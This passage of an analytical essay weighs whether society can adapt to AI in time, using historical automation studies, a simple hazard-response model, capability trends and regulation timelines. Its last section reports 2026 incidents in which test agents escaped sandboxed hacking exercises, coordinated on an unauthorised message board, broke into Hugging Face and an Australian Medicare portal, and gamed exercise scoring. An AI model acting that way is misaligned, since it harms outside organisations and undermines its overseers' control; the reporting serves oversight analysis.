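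*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares similar towns that switched to dial telephone service at different times. It uses census records for 2,845 towns and smaller cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of young telephone operators fell by 50% to 80%. The lost jobs were about 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired from.

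Feigenbaum and Gross traced individual operators from one census to the next, including through changes of name at marriage, and compared them with operators in towns that had not switched and with similar women in other jobs. Ten years later, operators over 25 whose towns had switched were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of any age who still worked, the switch raised the chance of having dropped to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points. In a government survey from the time, 51 of 78 displaced operators in two cities had jobs a year later, many of them after a period of unemployment and at lower pay.

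Girls who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of young women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed (up 0.03 points). More of them became secretaries and typists, at similar pay, or waitresses, at lower pay. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed such workers before, Feigenbaum and Gross find. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross read this as support for a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation makes workers easier to hire, which encourages firms to invent new uses for them.

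The margin of error for later cohorts is wide enough that, by the usual 5% standard, employment might have fallen by as much as the lost operator jobs. The recovery also depended on whether local employers were able and willing to hire young women. In cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment of young women fell after a switch. Towns that relied on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also did worse.

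### Wages and votes in industrial Britain

Altman's own example of successful adaptation is job change after the industrial revolution. Britain went through it first, and there the adjustment took much longer than a decade. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares output per worker with the average real wage:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
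| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

The worst years were 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow. Allen named this pause in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about half in the middle of the 19th, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%.

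In Allen's model, the new machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose. Owners saved and invested part of those profits, which sustained growth. By the middle of the century, capital had caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to rise with output. On this account, inequality helped fund the later rise in wages, but most of those who went without before wages rose did not live to benefit.

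The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than the standard series show, which would make workers the main winners. Allen does not find Clark's estimates convincing. Others accept the pause in wage growth but blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on grain. If they are right, the technology was less at fault.

Whichever wage series is correct, the political changes came late. Parliament passed acts in 1802 and 1819 to protect children in cotton mills, but provided no paid inspectors to enforce them. The Factory Act of 1833 created posts for the first four inspectors and banned children under nine from most textile mills. In 1847, Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours' work a day. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mostly to middle-class men. Many working men in towns first got the vote in 1867, and many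 in the countryside in 1884. Women got it on equal terms with men in 1928. A mill worker born in 1780 would have been 53 when the first inspectors started work and 87 when Parliament gave the vote to men like him.

Wages began to catch up a generation before most workers could vote, so the vote cannot have started the rise. Employers needed more workers as they added more machines, and competition for those workers raised pay. Workers could also stop a mill by going on strike, which helped them win political reforms.

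### Places and people after the China shock

Imports of cheap Chinese goods into the United States grew rapidly from the 1990s, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared 722 local labour markets in the mainland United States by how much each had specialised in goods China began to export, such as furniture. They used China's sales to eight other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growing productivity from that of changes in American demand. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

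Many economists had assumed workers would move to other industries or towns. Autor, Dorn and Hanson followed the same areas to 2019, about nine years after the surge in imports had levelled off, in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021). In the more exposed areas, a smaller share of adults had jobs and income per person was still lower. Government benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income. Meanwhile, shoppers all over the country had cheaper goods.

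In 2025 the three economists and two colleagues returned to the question in *Places versus People*, using records that track individual workers. This time they found that the number of jobs in the exposed areas had more than recovered after 2010, though the share of adults in work had not. The new jobs were mostly in lower-paid services such as health care, retail and hospitality. Most went to people who had been too young to work when the shock hit, and immigrants, women and graduates took a disproportionate share. Few former factory workers moved into them, and fewer people than before moved into or out of these areas.

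The telephone study found the same difference between generations, which affects what "society adapts quickly" can mean. A mayor in a former furniture town could show that employment had recovered, while a 50-year-old former furniture maker might never have found comparable work. Altman's first premise holds fairly well for places and later generations, but much less well for adults who are mid-career when the change arrives.

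### Whether the past cases are comparable

All of these cases come from societies that survived. Davis and Weinstein could measure Japan's recovery because Japan kept counting its people, although the census due in 1945 took place two years late. The Norse settlements in Greenland lasted more than four centuries and then disappeared. The last written record of them is of a wedding in 1408, and nobody there left an account of what went wrong. Archaeologists do study failed societies, but studies with figures as good as Japan's require a state that kept records. A collection of such studies will therefore make recovery look more common than it was.

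Optimists can also point out that people live in many places and in different circumstances, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes. Anyone who predicts extinction must therefore explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, and severe disruption alone does not show that they would. The past is fairly good evidence that some people would survive most shocks. But the paper treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, in which humanity loses its influence over the future for good, perhaps while living comfortably. The rebuilding of cities after earlier upheavals is poor evidence about whether humanity would avoid that outcome.

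The shocks also had limits that superintelligence might not have. Davis and Weinstein chose the bombing partly because it was temporary. In Cambodia, where some explosives stayed in the ground, recovery was worse. Mechanical switching was permanent, but it replaced a single task, and a young woman who could no longer become an operator could learn to type. The China shock hit whole towns, and adjustment was slower. These few cases differ in many ways, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Still, superintelligence would be both permanent and general. It might be closer to what Quarantelli calls a catastrophe than to a disaster, because it could affect the places and industries that might otherwise take in displaced workers or send help.

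The biggest difference is in how people recovered. In every earlier case, humans did the adapting, and displaced workers or their successors could move into work that machines could not do. The new switches could not take notes for a doctor, and imported furniture did not compete with local nurses. Even the end of Engels' pause depended on such work, because more machines raised wages only as long as they needed people to work with them. If new capital consists of AI systems that can do the whole job, including running other AI systems, investment gives workers competitors as well as tools, and Allen's recovery mechanism might never start.

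This is why Altman's second premise is much weaker than his first. But history does not support the pessimists either. No human society has faced machines that could do nearly all its work, and the usual analogy compares people to working horses, which could not vote, own shares or start a business. We can learn less from the historical cases about superintelligence than about AI that remains poor at some important kinds of work. If progress stalled at that point, what happened to telephone operators would be quite a good guide.

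### New tasks, new wants and human company

An optimist can reply that people have always underestimated how much work there would be. In 1920 few people would have predicted the medical stenographer. Autor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. So critics cannot conclude that there will be no jobs in 2050 just because they cannot name them. As machines make goods cheaper, people also have more money left for other things, and they develop new wants. Some of what they want, such as care, company and live performance, may be valuable because a person provides it.

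This reply combines two arguments that rest on different assumptions. The argument from new tasks holds only if people keep an advantage in at least some of the new work. Mowshowitz objected that superintelligence would do the new work better too. Economists usually answer that people would not become useless just because AI did the work better. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, if AI capacity is scarce and has better uses, it can make economic sense to leave some work to people.

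But that argument does not guarantee a good wage. Suppose that AI can do an hour of a person's work for a total cost of $c$, including what its computing power could have earned elsewhere. An employer who cares only about the result will not pay a wage $w$ higher than that:

$$w \le c$$

If computing stays scarce and valuable, $c$ might be high and people might earn more than they do now. If it becomes cheap and abundant, as Altman wants, $c$ could fall below what a person needs to live on. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, one of the two economists behind the theory of new tasks, models what happens once computing can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages approach the value of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero even if some people still work.

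The argument from human company is stronger, because the limit does not apply when the customer wants a person. A parent may prefer a human nursery teacher even at ten times the price of an AI one. But such jobs can support most of the population only if enough customers have money to spend and keep that preference when the AI is much cheaper and perhaps kinder and more patient. If most income goes to the owners of AI systems, demand for human care will depend on how those owners spend it or how much of it the state redistributes.

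Live music offers a small test of whether a preference for human workers protects their jobs. When films with recorded sound arrived in the late 1920s, American cinemas dismissed thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films. The American Federation of Musicians campaigned against "canned music", and many people still enjoyed live performance, but they did not value it enough to keep an orchestra in every cinema. Concerts survived, and some musicians became very rich. Care may be different, because people have closer relationships with a nurse or a teacher than with a cinema violinist.

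The displaced workers would also have to be able to do the new work. Research on the China shock suggests that few workers like a 50-year-old furniture maker retrained as carers, even though health care was hiring nearby. Those jobs went mostly to the next generation. An economy based on human company might therefore suit people who grow up expecting it, but still leave many of today's accountants and programmers without comparable work for the rest of their careers.

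## Whether adaptation can keep pace with AI

People might be able to adapt to superintelligence, but not in time. Altman assumes that society will adapt fast enough and that it can recover from its mistakes. These assumptions are linked, because a society that can recover from any mistake does not need to learn quickly.

### A simple model of falling behind

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities for AI. Let $H$ be the hazard that AI creates and $D$ the part of it that society has protected itself against. The hazard grows at a constant rate $g$, and society closes the gap at a rate $r$:

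$$H' = gH, \qquad D' = r(H - D)$$

A prime marks a rate of change. The unprotected amount, $H - D$, therefore grows by $gH$ and shrinks by $r(H - D)$. Dividing it by $H$ gives the unprotected share, $u$, which changes at the rate

$$u' = g - (g + r)\,u$$

The share rises when it is small and falls when it is large, so it settles where the right-hand side is zero:

$$u = \frac{g}{g + r}$$

Suppose society would close half the gap between a hazard and its protection against it in two years if the hazard stopped growing. If the hazard instead doubles every seven years, the unprotected share of it settles at about 22%. If it doubles every four months, the share settles at about 86%.

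The slower case isn't safe either, because once the share has settled, the unprotected amount grows as fast as the hazard. If some amount of unprotected hazard would do irreversible damage, both societies eventually reach it, and a single increase in $r$ or decrease in $g$ only delays this. To stay below that threshold permanently, society must respond faster and faster as the hazard grows, or the hazard must stop growing.

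The model's biggest limit is that it treats growth in capability as growth in harm. An AI system that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as dangerous. Some hazards require a laboratory or accomplices, while others may appear all at once when a system becomes good enough. The equations also leave out protection that people build in advance and the possibility that a richer society could survive larger losses. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The model is useful mainly for showing that a two-year response can be adequate for a long time against one hazard and hopeless against another.

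### How fast capability is growing

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human programmer takes to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

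METR originally estimated that horizons double every seven months. For models released in 2024 and 2025, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It warns that the faster trend could be an artefact, because METR measures coding, which AI companies concentrate on. But a broader index from the research group Epoch AI also shows that progress roughly doubled in speed in early 2024.

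These figures are very uncertain. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because every task can be scored by a computer, none involves working with or against other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes. He also criticizes METR for using a small, biased sample of people to estimate how long the tasks take humans.

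Data from real work suggest that AI models handle much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the company's figure upwards, and about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on the benchmark trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Gaps of that size are only about five doublings, which would take less than two years at a four-month doubling time. The growth rate therefore matters more, and by Naam's account OpenAI's real-work figure also grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026. That is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, benchmarks are a poor guide to $g$ as well as to the present level.

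The speed-up METR found at Anthropic is also less certain than its statistical error suggests. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. Spending cannot keep accelerating forever, so a slowdown is more likely if they are right than if METR is.

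A four-month doubling time is therefore close to the fast readings of one kind of capability. Nobody has a comparable figure for harm.

### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act gives a measured example of institutional delay:

| Step | Date | Time since proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
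| First bans apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Most rules for high-risk uses apply | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The last two dates are later than the Act first required because in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, there would be about 11 doublings between the proposal and December 2027, an increase of more than 2,000-fold.

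ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, so the EU did adapt the law while writing it, though this complicated the negotiations.

The table makes Europe look less protected than it was. Companies often prepare for a law before it applies, and older laws on product safety, privacy and discrimination already covered some uses of AI. The delay is most serious when existing law does not cover a new problem. Even then, regulators can sometimes act within months, but only if they already have the legal power to do so.

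### A century in a decade

Faster progress in AI could also speed up the rest of technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

The argument rests on growth rates. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and each year's algorithms need about a third as much computing as the previous year's to get the same result. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after training add perhaps another threefold gain a year. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does only a little of the world's research, but once AI contributes as much as human researchers, the total starts to grow at closer to AI's rate.

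MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more research effort to speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. But they think the overall speedup would be large enough to fit a century of progress into a decade.

To show what that would mean, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the participants would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

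MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. Likewise, in the rate model, multiplying both $g$ and $r$ by ten leaves the unprotected share unchanged. But people would still think, argue and learn at their usual speed, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of ordinary technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In the rate model, if only the hazard grows ten times as fast, the slower society's unprotected share rises from 22% to 74%.

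They argue that society should prepare for faster progress and cannot leave every problem to aligned superintelligence, though they do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall. Some problems arise before such help exists, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people start on them early. This is a serious difficulty for Altman's plan, because he wants to solve alignment first and seems willing to leave much of the rest until afterwards.

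### The case that society has time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think forecasts of sudden change leave out most of the steps between a laboratory result and its effects on the world. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate stages. Each stage takes time, so they expect the economic transformation to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

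One of their examples is electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought small gains, and the large ones came when owners redesigned whole factories and retrained their workers.

Caution also slows adoption where mistakes can cause serious harm. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed. Hospitals learn from failures like this to test new tools carefully, which takes time.

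In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor applied the argument to software engineering, where AI has spread fastest. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* divides the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering a product that somebody takes responsibility for. AI shortens the execution. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI now writes most of the code and that the number of employed engineers is still growing. Mounk replied that new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start and need much less human judgement. If he is right, the delay could last only until those companies displace the old ones.

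Surveys of businesses mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. One of the three below is a National Bureau of Economic Research study of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, described in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). Another, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), covers alumni of a Goldman Sachs small-business programme. The third uses Ramp's payment records, and its latest figures come from Inc. Russia.

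| Firms | Use of AI | Depth of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6,000 in four countries, winter 2025–26 | 69% use it | 89% saw no effect on productivity over three years |
| 2,473 US small businesses, August 2026 | 86% use it | 15% have fully integrated it into core operations |
| More than 85,000 US customers of Ramp, October 2026 | 56.8% pay for it | The median firm spends $16.32 per employee a month |

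Most firms have AI, but few depend on it. That doesn't mean adoption is slow everywhere. Customer support rose from 0.8% of Ramp customers' AI spending in June to 13.3% in October. The average price of AI output fell by 21% in a month, so spending understates the growth in use. The four-country survey ended in January 2026, too early to show the effects of that year's models.

Even shallow adoption of AI can happen faster than oversight develops. Of the small-business owners who used AI, 74% had no formal policy for employees' use of it. They may have had plenty of time to write one, but time helps only if people use it to prepare. Narayanan told Mounk that policymakers took well over a decade to respond to the effects of social media, and he expects similar problems with AI.

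His view is also limited in scope. He and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they do not know what comes after it. They leave out military AI. So even if they are right that society has time before a transition, they have not shown that it could adapt to systems that outperform people at nearly all cognitive work.

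### Harm without adoption

In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the argument from slow diffusion does not cover misuse. An attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. They think the important questions about misuse are whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders and whether society has built enough resilience.

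This concession matters because slow adoption can make misuse worse. A criminal can try a new AI system the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, test the system and train its staff before using it for defence. In such cases, the slow pace of organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor describe puts defenders at a disadvantage.

Computer security already has this problem. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities on its own, some in decades-old code, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. Defenders can fix the flaws such a system finds, but attackers can exploit them wherever nobody has installed the fix. Kapoor and Narayanan say that models anyone can download and run are only months behind the most capable closed ones, so restricting access gives defenders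 only a few extra months.

They have a good reply to the pessimists. Automated tools that anyone could use could already find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. But the two admit that early computer worms completely upset the balance for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI.

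Biological attacks are harder to speed up because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, even if AI supplies the knowledge. The danger may therefore grow much more slowly than AI's capabilities, and governments can intervene at these physical steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Adoption surveys also miss AI developers' use of their own systems. A company that builds a powerful AI system is its first user and may give it access to research code, computing resources and other systems before anyone else can buy it. The system could cause serious harm during testing even if the median firm spends little on AI.

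### What AI can speed up

An optimist can reply that AI will speed up adaptation too. Narayanan and Kapoor divide work into deciding, executing and delivering. They designed this division for jobs, but it also helps describe how governments adapt. AI can shorten many of the executing steps. It can search reports for early signs of harm, compare possible rules, draft legislation and write software patches much faster than people can.

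Defenses can take years to deploy even after they have been developed. In December 2026, US agencies and companies including Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026). The US standards agency had published the main standards for it more than two years earlier, but older encryption still had to be replaced in systems all over the world. Haste can also cause failures. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) mentions systems that crashed in November 2026 because their operators had to patch them quickly.

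Decisions that need public consent are even harder to speed up. If a parliament has a five-year term, voters may get only one chance to replace it in that time, and in the faster case of the rate model the hazard doubles 15 times between elections. AI could explain a bill to every voter in plain language, but voters would still need time to argue about it and see whether earlier promises came true. Trust also takes time, because people cannot know whether a new AI auditor is reliable over several years until it has worked that long, although tests can give some evidence sooner.

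Some delays are just bad procedure. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that American regulators held a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules required at least 15 days' public notice. Governments could shorten such steps before the next emergency. They could also act by decree, which is faster because it removes the public's chance to object. Decrees could support Altman's premise that adaptation will be fast enough while undermining his assumption that people direct it.

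Suppose AI shortened the half-life of society's response from two years to one without any loss of consent. In the slower case of the rate model, the unprotected share would fall from 22% to 12.5%, which would delay the irreversible threshold by almost six years. In the faster case, the share would fall from 86% to 75%, which would delay the threshold by about three weeks. Better institutions are worth having in both cases, but in the faster one reform would hardly matter unless it continued or something also slowed the hazard.

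### Preparing in advance

Society can avoid the two-year delay by building protection before a hazard arrives. This is the idea behind the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, which Zaremba presents as a response to the speed of AI.

The programme has four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In biology, it favours protection that works against many pathogens, such as indoor air cleaning and protective equipment. This is sensible for a fast-moving hazard because nobody has to identify the pathogen first. In cybersecurity, the Foundation plans to concentrate on organisations with less money, the ones Kapoor and Narayanan worry about.

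The Foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion across several programmes over the next year. It has also promised $25 billion for AI resilience and life sciences over a longer period, but has not said how much will go to resilience. Money can pay for air filters, security staff and perhaps independent testing of AI systems, but it cannot buy public consent. The four areas leave out courts, elections and the ability of governments to work without AI, so even a very successful programme would protect society mainly against particular shocks. The Foundation may also be the wrong body to prepare governments, since it controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it.

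Kapoor and Narayanan also want much more investment in resilience. They say governments have been slow to provide it because legislators must approve the money, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of local bodies must do the work. In the United States, too many people can block each step. Restrictions on AI companies look easier because the president can sometimes impose them alone.

Preparation also depends on people anticipating developments. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic. If specialists with access to a company's internal data are surprised, most ministries will be too. General protections are therefore more likely to help than plans for one predicted crisis, but there may be no general protection against losing control of the AI systems that run the crisis response.

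### Losses that leave nobody to adapt

People can learn from a mistake only if someone survives it and can still act, which is the point of Mowshowitz's comparison with decapitation. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone. AI systems could also take over the economy and the state in a way that people could not reverse, even if everybody survived in comfort.

This objection does not show that either outcome is likely, so someone who thinks both are extremely improbable can accept it and still be an optimist. Kapoor and Narayanan would also ask for strong evidence before governments restrict AI to prevent harms that nobody has yet seen. They warn that a policy based only on restriction could fail suddenly if a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train.

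But the objection does limit what resilience can do. Society can learn how severe a cyberattack hospitals can survive by watching some fail and helping them recover. It cannot find an irreversible threshold this way, because nobody could use the lesson afterwards. Even after many recoveries, a shock slightly worse than any so far could cross such a threshold. Protection against losses of this kind has to work the first time, whether it consists of safer AI systems, limits on their use or slower development.

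In the rate model, $r$ is the speed at which people close the gap. It is zero after extinction and for any problem that survivors no longer have the power to fix, however quickly AI repairs everything else.

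## How institutions coped with AI in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has figures for the rate model, but several incidents in 2026 left dated records of how long particular people took to notice a problem, warn those affected and fix it. In two of them, OpenAI agents got into other organisations' computers without being told to. Another was a rush of newly discovered software flaws in October. AI's effect on jobs is a slower shock, and economists still disagree about how much of it has arrived.

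### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using exercises on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Some of the agents escaped these computers and looked for answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials, private code and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and attributes most of it to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

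The technical report that OpenAI published at the same time shows that staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the message board's significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking exercises | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
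| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal server, and responders found signs of a serious compromise | OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and rebuilt the message board | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
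| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to link its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public the next day |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the responsible family of models, including a leftover copy it found on 29 July |

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data were safe. The alert two days later was about other activity by the agents, inside OpenAI's own network, that had played no part in the break-in. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to replace them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned its agents were behind the attack because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the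 credentials. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned this from Hugging Face's investigators instead.

In terms of Bernardi and colleagues' cycle, OpenAI's staff had identified this risk more than six weeks before the break-in but failed to assess it, because the people who repaired the server in July did not realise that agents meant to work separately were cooperating. They restarted the tests after the repair, and the agents were online again a day later.

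OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its other work but not on these tests, a failure that is easier to fix than being unable to see the problem at all. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with this incident in mind.

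Outsiders can check only part of the story. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the account of what staff missed in May and June rests mainly on OpenAI's word. That account is more credible because it is embarrassing. Still, METR wants independent researchers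 to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and it has good reason to.

OpenAI also slowed down. It stopped all work with the model responsible on 25 July and later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its newest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI says the pause came at significant cost. In the rate model, a pause slows the growth of the hazard while it lasts, but OpenAI's pause does not affect other developers' models, and the company expects those, including ones anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon.

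### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, but the company did not find out until August. The agent was researching medical spending when it got past the restrictions on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. It retrieved non-public files but, according to OpenAI, no patient records. The government's systems did not detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

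The agent got into the Medicare web portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that OpenAI began the search because of the July break-in involving Hugging Face. People are supposed to learn from mistakes this way, but without the July break-in, the June one might never have come to light.

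News of the breach spread slowly after OpenAI learned of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. On 10 September, almost 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it, OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived, and the public found out on 24 September.

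The old portal's unnoticed weakness is more consistent with the poor compliance of Australia's government bodies than with the country's high cybersecurity ranking, but one incident cannot show which is the better guide to its readiness. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and the minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site.

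OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On 10 November, Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review and announced a regulator that could impose large penalties, as part of a bill planned for 2027. He said the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review's wording, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is more cautious, recommending that the government "consider" mandatory reporting and explore options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The government has not published the review's findings.

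Australia had no rule requiring developers to report breaches by their agents, so OpenAI did not ignore one. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament in October that reporting was voluntary for now and that they would welcome a duty to report. Until Australia has such a rule, its government may learn of the next breach only if the developer looks for it and chooses to report it.

### October's software flaws

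Some security specialists called October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious flaws became public within a few days. The main cases, as described by Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*, were these:

| What researchers found | First remedy | What was left to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret keys behind some website certificates, issued by the Indian company eMudhra, were easy to guess and had been since April 2025. Browser makers got proof on 20 October. | Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours and Mozilla in under three | Many systems other than browsers needed a separate update or a manual fix |
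| Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose language is identifiable. Its maintainers gave notice on 20 October. | A patch on 21 October | Website owners had to install it, and it did not cover older versions |
| A flaw in GitLab, a tool for software developers, affecting 12 years of releases, and a serious flaw in Java | Patches by 22 October | Users had to install them |
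| More than 1,400 flaws in Microsoft products | One monthly update, the largest Microsoft had ever issued | Administrators had to test and install it |

AI helped find the PHP flaws and probably several of the others. Sundararajan notes in *Black October* that people had suspected this kind of weakness in PHP as early as 2004 but could never make an attack work. AI helped the defenders in that respect, since the flaws already existed and OpenAI's security programme led the team that developed the fixes.

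PHP's maintainers gave website owners about 18 hours' notice to prepare for the patch, but someone accidentally leaked details of the flaws more than 12 hours before the patch was due. The US National Security Agency urged owners to install the patch as soon as it came out, or take their sites offline until they could. Several European government websites went offline. The head of Cloudflare, which sells protection against cyberattacks, said the company had detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws.

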